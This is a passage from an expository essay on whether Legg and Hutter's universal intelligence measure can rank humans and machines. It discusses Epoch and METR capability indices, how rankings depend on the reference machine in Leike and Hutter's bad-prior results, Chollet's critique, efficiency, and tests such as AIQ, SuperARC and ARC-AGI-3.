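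Neither scale has a maximum, because for every growth rate there is a faster one, and an opponent with enough extra time can always outguess the agent. Hutter had suggested that the real world might be unlimitedly richer than chess, and the scale of intelligence therefore unbounded, though he thought it hard to make such arguments rigorous. Hibbard's evaders provide one rigorous example of a scale that can express a rise without limit, but they give no reason to expect one. Hibbard notes that, according to current physics, the universe contains a finite amount of information. If so, every real machine has a finite number of states and therefore a highest level it can reach.

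### Two measures of current AI systems

The same choice affects how people read the progress of existing systems. The Epoch Capabilities Index rests on a method called benchmark stitching. Epoch AI, a research organisation, assumes that each system has a single ability C, and that each test has a difficulty D and a steepness a. It then chooses the values that best fit thousands of results, using the formula

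expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A system whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it. Two systems that never took the same test can still be compared through other systems that share tests with each of them. The formula doesn't determine the scale's zero or unit, so Epoch sets them by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. As with degrees Celsius, one can compare differences between scores but not ratios, so the 1.19 ratio of GPT-5's score to GPT-4's is meaningless.

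METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports a system's ability as a length of time. It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the logarithm of that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted chance of success is 50%. The formula has the same form as Epoch's, with the logarithm of task length as difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon as ability. METR publishes the horizon itself, in minutes or hours, which is the exponential of the estimated ability.

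The table combines Epoch's index with the values in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). The third row is only the second row rewritten.

| | GPT-4 (March 2023) | o3 (April 2025) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Share of the rise that came after o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch index | 125.8 | 147.1 | 150.0 | 12% |
| METR horizon in minutes | 3.5 | 121 | 214 | 44% |
| METR horizon in doublings above one minute | 1.8 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 14% |

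The first interval lasted 25 months and the second less than four. Measured in minutes, progress became about five times faster after o3. Measured in doublings, it continued at nearly the same pace, and on Epoch's index it slowed slightly. Most of the disagreement between the two organisations' numbers disappears when both are put on a form of logarithmic scale. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both organisations assume the same S-shaped relation between ability and success.

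Three models are too few to establish a trend, but longer series show progress accelerating even when it is counted in doublings. METR's January table gives a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. Epoch AI, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, estimates that the best score on its index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. So the acceleration around 2024 is not merely a result of measuring progress in minutes.

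Newer values are available mainly for the index. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) puts that model at 167, 17 points above GPT-5 after 13 months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives only a lower bound of 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. In March, METR also corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. For GPT-5, a 20% cut would be 43 minutes, or about a third of a doubling.

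Genewein and colleagues consider benchmark stitching a sound framework for extrapolating capabilities, but it does not estimate Υ, and neither does METR's measure. People choose the tests for both because they find the tasks useful or interesting, and they don't weight each test by the length of the shortest program that describes it, as Υ would. METR's unit is human working time, while Υ makes no reference to people. Both measures are also based on tests of finished models, whereas Υ scores an agent over its whole lifetime.

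The most important difference for arguments about an explosion is that Υ averages rewards. Suppose five tasks take people 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 minutes, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32, and a system with horizon h completes a task of length t with probability h/(h + t). With METR's horizons, GPT-4 would score 0.458, o3 0.802 and GPT-5 0.833. The step from o3 to GPT-5 makes up 8% of the total rise in score, compared with 44% of the rise in horizon measured in minutes. A horizon of 16 hours would raise the score to 0.893, and an unlimited horizon would raise it to 0.969.

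## Whether the measure can rank humans and machines reliably

Legg's argument holds only if a machine that scores above people does so whichever technical choices go into the measure. Rescaling the scores preserves their order, but changing the reference machine can change it, because every environment then gets a new program length and therefore a new weight.

### A ranking that depends on the reference machine

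In "hidden rule", described earlier, a formula produces digits that look random to a person, while a program that searches through possible formulas soon predicts them all. In a second environment, "faces", the screen shows a face in each round, and the agent earns a reward for pressing left if the face looks angry and right if it doesn't. Suppose a person earns 0.5 in "hidden rule" and 0.9 in "faces", while the search program earns 1 and 0.5.

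On most reference machines, a program that draws convincing faces is far longer than one that applies a formula. But an engineer could build a machine that draws faces as one of its basic instructions, just as some programming languages include commands for graphics. On that machine, "faces" has the shorter program. With made-up lengths, the scores are:

| Reference machine | Bits for "hidden rule" | Bits for "faces" | Person's score | Search program's score |
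|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 6 | 0.077 | 0.133 |
| With built-in faces | 6 | 3 | 0.120 | 0.078 |

The person and the program behave the same way in both rows, but the program ranks first in one row and the person ranks first in the other. Changing each program length by three bits is enough to reverse the order.

### AIXI with a badly chosen machine

AIXI needs a reference machine too, because its starting weights are also 2^(−K). In their paper on bad universal priors (a prior is a set of starting weights), Leike and Hutter examine how much harm a bad choice of machine could do. For any computable rule of behaviour, such as "do nothing", they construct a reference machine on which AIXI follows that rule for as long as the rule's expected reward stays above some tiny value ε.

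The construction gives about half of the weight to an environment that contains a threat. This environment behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture of all environments while the agent obeys the rule, but never gives any reward again once the agent disobeys. The ordinary mixture itself gets a weight of only ε/2. With ε = 0.001, AIXI is 99.9% certain that the threat is real, so it expects a reward of at most about 0.001 from disobeying. It expects more from obeying, so it obeys. Experience cannot change this certainty, because an obedient agent sees the same things whether the threat is real or not.

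Suppose AIXI earns a reward for each bit of a sequence it guesses correctly, and the rule gets only every third bit right. AIXI then guesses a third of the bits correctly, which is worse than flipping a coin. Solomonoff's method of pure prediction doesn't have this weakness. A forecaster sees the right answer whatever it guessed, so changing the reference machine adds at most a fixed number of errors. As an agent, AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes, and it may never take the one that would correct its beliefs. AIXI does not come to act optimally in every computable environment, although researchers once conjectured that it would, and Meulemans and colleagues cite bad priors among the reasons.

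Another of Leike and Hutter's machines gives every agent the same score, provided that only the first m rounds count. Every program on this machine starts with m extra bits, and each bit determines whether the machine secretly swaps the agent's two possible actions in one of those rounds. All patterns of swaps are equally likely, so no action is better than any other.

An AIXI built on the threatening machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum of Υ when the measure uses ordinary weights. Changing the measure's weights instead can also lower AIXI's score. An environment that sends the agent to "hell" after AIXI's first action and to "heaven" after any other is computable, so some reference machine gives it 99.9% of the weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. Every computable agent, even one that does nothing,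 scores almost the maximum under some reference machine.

If Hutter is right that a computer could reproduce a person's choices, this last result applies to people too. For any given person, one reference machine would put her so close to Υmax that no AI could noticeably outrank her, and another would put her near the bottom. Scores under the heaven-and-hell machine also don't form the continuum on which Genewein and colleagues rely. Unless an agent tosses a coin for its first action, it scores below 0.001 or above 0.999, so a person's "level" would depend on the first button she pressed.

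Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is entirely subjective and that AIXI is a "relative theory", although it may still serve as a gold standard for AI. Their proofs show that rigged reference machines exist, but not that the reference machines anyone would actually choose give different rankings of people and computers. The main replies focus on this gap.

### Translators, natural machines and training data

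One reply is that the choice of machine matters only up to a constant, because a translator of fixed length lets any universal machine run another's programs. Genewein and colleagues note that people often treat the choice as irrelevant in the limit for this reason, but add that it may matter in practice.

If translation adds at most a constant c bits in either direction, no weight changes by more than a factor of 2^c. An agent therefore still outscores another on the new machine if its original score was more than 2^(2c) times as high. But for a translator of only ten bits, the required ratio is about a million, and scores don't differ that much. In the earlier example with three environments, the best possible agent scored only 2.2 times as much as a random one.

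Requiring short translators doesn't exclude bad machines either. Leike and Hutter calculate that the threatening machine with ε = 0.001 needs only ten extra bits to run any program written for the ordinary machine. Translating in the other direction requires describing the ordinary machine and the rule, and a rule such as "do nothing" is short.

Another reply is to use only natural machines. Leike and Hutter say that people should regard their two constructions as unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of "natural". In 2010 Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily universal machines simulate one another, but the stable probability distribution over machines that he was looking for does not exist. One could instead accept only machines with short translators to and from some trusted machine, but somebody would have to choose the trusted machine.

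Legg and Veness accept that bad reference machines exist, but expect a fairly simple, natural one to behave sensibly. They point out that even ordinary programming languages favour different abilities. A machine like Lisp gives more weight to environments that involve lists, and one like Prolog to environments with logical rules. They also consider a more complex machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in, which would bring the weights closer to the frequencies of problems in the real world. It would be harder to build, and they chose a simple one. Natural machines probably rule out absurd results, such as rating an agent that does nothing as brilliant. They are less help in ranking closely matched agents with different strengths, because a machine with graphics commands, for example, is not obviously unnatural either.

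Legg and Hutter suggested letting agents train on sample environments before the test. Legg and Veness say that a very powerful agent such as AIXI would then score highly on any reference machine, because enough evidence overrides the starting weights. Genewein and colleagues similarly suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a general predictor on it. Training would counteract the threatening machine if a trainer forced the agent to break the rule once and then rewarded it, but it would not counteract a threat that began only after the training.

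However, training helps the agent without changing the test's weights. Legg and Veness also say that the reference machine still matters for more limited agents, which include people and every real computer. The safest claim of superiority is that a machine beats people in nearly every environment anyone would think of including. Even that machine loses to a person under some reference machines, because it is always possible to choose one that gives most of the weight to an environment that rewards the person's exact choices.

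### Which environments should count

Υ averages over all computable environments, but people and machines act in only one of them. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that some agents do better than AIXI on Earth because they start out knowing a lot about it. AIXI would be an unsafe driver, even though it would outperform a purpose-built driving system in environments that have nothing to do with driving. People also start out with knowledge about Earth, such as how objects fall and what other people want, but this knowledge is useless in most computable environments.

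The AI researcher François Chollet gives a different version of the objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its starting knowledge, its amount of experience, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. He argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can reach almost any level of skill at a chosen task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. He also argues that a measure must specify its range of tasks. Human intelligence is specialised for human problems, so a comparison with people makes sense only on tasks within that range and for systems with similar starting knowledge. He proposes tasks that require only knowledge people have from very early in life, such as counting, simple geometry, and the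 fact that objects persist.

Suppose two programs win 90% of their board games, one after a hundred practice games and the other after a hundred million. If they practised before the test, they earn the same reward in that environment, though Chollet would call the first more intelligent. Learning quickly during the test does raise an agent's Υ score, but the score doesn't distinguish the ability to learn from prior knowledge. This is a serious problem for explaining why a machine outscores a person. It matters less for Legg's conclusion, since a machine that could achieve far more than any person would be just as important if most of its knowledge came from its training data.

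Genewein and colleagues accept that average performance over all computable worlds may not be what matters for useful AI. But removing the irrelevant tasks would require strong assumptions about which tasks are irrelevant, and AIXI would lose many of its optimality results. They prefer to keep every task and change the weights, for example by choosing a different reference machine. Leike and Hutter used that choice to rig the measure, but it can also be used to give more weight to tasks people care about.

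Reweighting the environments could make some rankings much more stable. Suppose tasks of human interest share 99% of the weight and all other computable environments share 1%. If a machine's average on the human tasks is 0.05 higher than a person's, those tasks put it 0.0495 ahead in the weighted total. The person can regain at most 0.01 on everything else, so the machine stays ahead whichever reference machine sets the weights of the remaining 1%. People would still have to agree on which tasks are of human interest and how much each should count. They would also give up a scale that makes no reference to people, which was one of Υ's main attractions.

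### The cost of computing

Υ also doesn't account for how much computing an agent does. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces Υ with a finite list of tasks, each with a weight and a success score between 0 and 1, and treats the total as a property of the algorithm and its hardware together. The comparison can then include energy use. If a machine scored 0.8 using 10,000 watts and a person scored 0.6 using the brain's 25 watts, the machine would have the higher score, but the person's score per watt would be 300 times the machine's.

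Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, suggest restating Υ with Schmidhuber's Speed Prior, which gives less weight to environments that take a long time to compute. This would make the measure easier to calculate, but it would not count the agent's own computing time, so an agent could still take a century over every move without lowering its score.

Legg and Hutter treat efficiency as a separate property, so reporting performance and resource use as two numbers would serve most purposes better than combining them into a single score.

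### Tests built from the theory

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, designed a test for any biological or artificial system, whatever its intelligence or speed. An examiner can stop the test at any time and get an approximate score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. The test adapts to the examinee's level, so it does not waste time on environments that are far too easy or too hard. It gives complex environments more weight than Υ does, and some versions take the examinee's speed into account.

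The environments must react to actions quickly, distinguish between agents, and be balanced, which means that an agent acting at random has an expected score of zero. Hernández-Orallo also designed a class of environments in which no sequence of actions can trap the agent in a heaven or a hell. This excludes the threat that Leike and Hutter later used, which depends on a hell, but it also excludes fatal mistakes, which are possible in the real world.

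Legg and Veness kept closer to the original measure. Their Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ, avoids calculating K by choosing environments at random. A coin toss decides each bit of a program, so shorter programs appear more often, in proportion to their weights, and the average reward over a large sample estimates the agent's score.

Legg and Veness used a version of BF, a programming language with eight symbols, as their reference machine. They added a symbol for random numbers so that environments could involve chance. Each environment is a program that, in every round, reads the agent's recent actions and writes a reward between −100 and +100, followed by an observation. Some programs never stop, so they discarded the about 10% that took more than 1,000 steps in a round. They ran each remaining program twice, once with the signs of the rewards reversed, which gives a random agent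 a score of zero.

They tested the random agent and five learners. The simplest, Freq, records the average reward for each action and ignores its observations. Three were versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term reward of each action in each situation. The fifth was MC-AIXI, the approximation of AIXI by Veness and colleagues. For each of the cheaper agents they sampled 10,000 programs. After runs of 100,000 rounds, the ranking from lowest to highest was:

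- the random agent
- Freq
- Q(0), the basic version of Q-learning
- Q(λ), which also passes credit back to earlier actions
- HLQ(λ), which adjusts its own learning rate
- MC-AIXI

Legg and Veness expected this order. In shorter runs every learner scored lower and MC-AIXI lost its lead, because its complex model of the world takes longer to learn. More search consistently raised MC-AIXI's score. Using more of its history stopped helping at a depth of about eight, though the measurements were too imprecise to be sure. Changes to the number of symbols, the order of the outputs and the time limit made little difference.

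Legg and Veness call this a single data point in favour of natural machines, and take some hope from BF being the first and only one they tried. Vadinský repeated the test in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018). The four simpler learners performed much as before, but MC-AIXI's results differed, and changing the number of available actions had some effect, contrary to the original report. He considers the test reliable overall, but dependent on the reference machine and sensitive to its settings.

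Legg and Veness tested no people in their experiment, but they looked through a variety of the sampled environment programs themselves. They found those with fewer than five symbols not very interesting, and by about 30 symbols, many seemed incomprehensible to them. This is informal evidence that people would score well below a perfect agent on such a test, but it doesn't show how the learning programs did on the same environments.

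### People and Q-learning on the same test

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave 20 people and a machine that used Q-learning the same test, a simplified version of Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's without its adaptation to the examinee's level. The people were doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department, aged between 20 and 50.

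Each environment was a small network of cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved around it in a repeating pattern and left positive and negative rewards in the cells they visited. The examinee could see everything but did not know which character was which. An effective strategy was to identify Good and stay close to it. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, because a symbol such as a skull would have revealed which character was Evil. Each examinee completed seven environments, with three to nine cells and 20 to 80 moves each, for a total of 350 moves. At about four seconds per move, the test took a person a little over 20 minutes.

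| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward (from −1 to 1) | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between complexity and reward | −0.257 | −0.444 |

The difference between the averages was not statistically significant (p = 0.506). The published statistics imply a 95% range of roughly −0.05 to 0.09 for Q-learning's true lead, so people may have been slightly better or somewhat worse. The range excludes a large human advantage. People and Q-learning both did worse as the characters' movements became more complex, and Q-learning's results fell more consistently.

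Some features of the experiment favoured the machine. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues chose the program's settings by trying 400 combinations on environments of this kind. The program also started each environment afresh, while people carried over what they remembered from the previous one, which may have helped or confused them.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues wrote that they did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and concluded that the test was not general enough. They thought the main problem was that it weighted simple environments heavily. Good and Evil followed a fixed pattern and never reacted to the player, so players had little opportunity to build on earlier knowledge or deal with other minds. The researchers suggested that more complex patterns alone would not help, because people already found the hardest ones very difficult. Legg and Veness suspected that patterns of this kind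 suit algorithms better than people.

A defender of Υ could accept the result. Legg and Hutter had already suggested that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because human brains are specialised. This reply is consistent, but it undermines the use of the measure in arguments about superintelligence. If a simple table-based program can match people, a machine that scores above them need not be remarkable. Legg's conclusion matters because a superintelligence would be far better than people at things like science and strategy, which the 2011 test hardly measured.

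### New tests in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still trying to build general tests on related ideas. *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)* (Pereyda and Holder, 2025) proposes a measure based on the complexity and similarity of tasks from several domains. It is a different measure from Legg and Veness's, which is also called AIQ. *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues, 2026) uses sequences of increasing complexity to test claims about general intelligence and superintelligence without relying on questions written for people. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues find that language models asked for the pattern behind a sequence mostly return the equivalent of "print the sequence".

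Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, objects that most of SuperARC's items are binary strings and that some may have more than one reasonable continuation. He dealt with the second problem in a 1998 test of letter series by excluding ambiguous items such as a, b, b, c, c. That series could continue with c, if the nth letter appears n times, or with d, if every letter after the first appears twice, and the two rules are about equally simple.

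Hernández-Orallo's new test uses a language model as its reference machine. A "program" is a description in ordinary words, such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy", and its length depends on the probability the model assigns to those words. A word with a probability of 1/16 adds 4 bits. The model processes the sequence before the description, so a description that the sequence suggests is more probable and therefore shorter. To get the difficulty of a problem, he adds to this length the logarithm of the number of tokens, or pieces of words, that the model processes in carrying out the description. Processing 1,024 tokens adds 10 bits. Unlike Υ, the test therefore includes computing time in the difficulty of its problems.

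He gave the test to twelve language models, using a fairly small model of 14 billion parameters as the reference machine. The models succeeded less often as the calculated difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. Their estimated abilities had a correlation of 0.76 with the Epoch index. The test can also produce certified problems about 190 bits beyond the strongest model's ability, because its designer starts from the rule and does not have to solve the problem.

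A language model is a reasonable choice of natural machine for problems that people care about, because it has learned from human writing which ideas are simple to express. However, this choice is not neutral, and another model would assign different lengths. The test could help compare future machines whose abilities exceed those of the people who write the questions. But it only tests how well a machine continues sequences, and Legg and Veness objected that the 1998 version cannot measure exploration because it does not involve actions.

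### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation runs a series of tests that began with Chollet's 2019 paper. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar environments resembling small video games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all the environments. Hernández-Orallo notes that the tests had to be completely redesigned because several versions had already saturated, meaning that AI systems scored too close to the maximum to be told apart.

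A language model takes such a test through a harness, the software that passes observations to the model and carries out its actions. Changing what the harness lets the model remember also changes how the model chooses actions, so the same model with two such harnesses is two different agents and can get different scores. Anyone who claims that a model matches people therefore has to specify the harness.

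ARC-AGI-3 should give better evidence about people and machines than the 2011 experiment. To succeed at it, an examinee has to explore an unfamiliar world and form a theory of how it works. In the 2011 experiment, the examinee could see everything and mainly had to work out which character was Good.

However, a score on ARC-AGI-3 does not estimate Υ. The environments are few and carefully designed, and nobody weights them by the length of their programs. Hernández-Orallo remarks that the formal theory in Chollet's paper has no practical role in the tests, and that the designers mostly make the items by hand and judge difficulty by human performance. Language models also take the test after their training, whereas Υ would score the training algorithm from its first round.

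The choice of environments matters most for claims about superintelligence. ARC-AGI-3 includes only problems that people can solve, so "hidden rule" would not qualify. This also means that no machine can solve more of the environments than people can. A machine that scores 100% might be no more capable than people, or far more capable, and finding out which would require problems that people can't solve.
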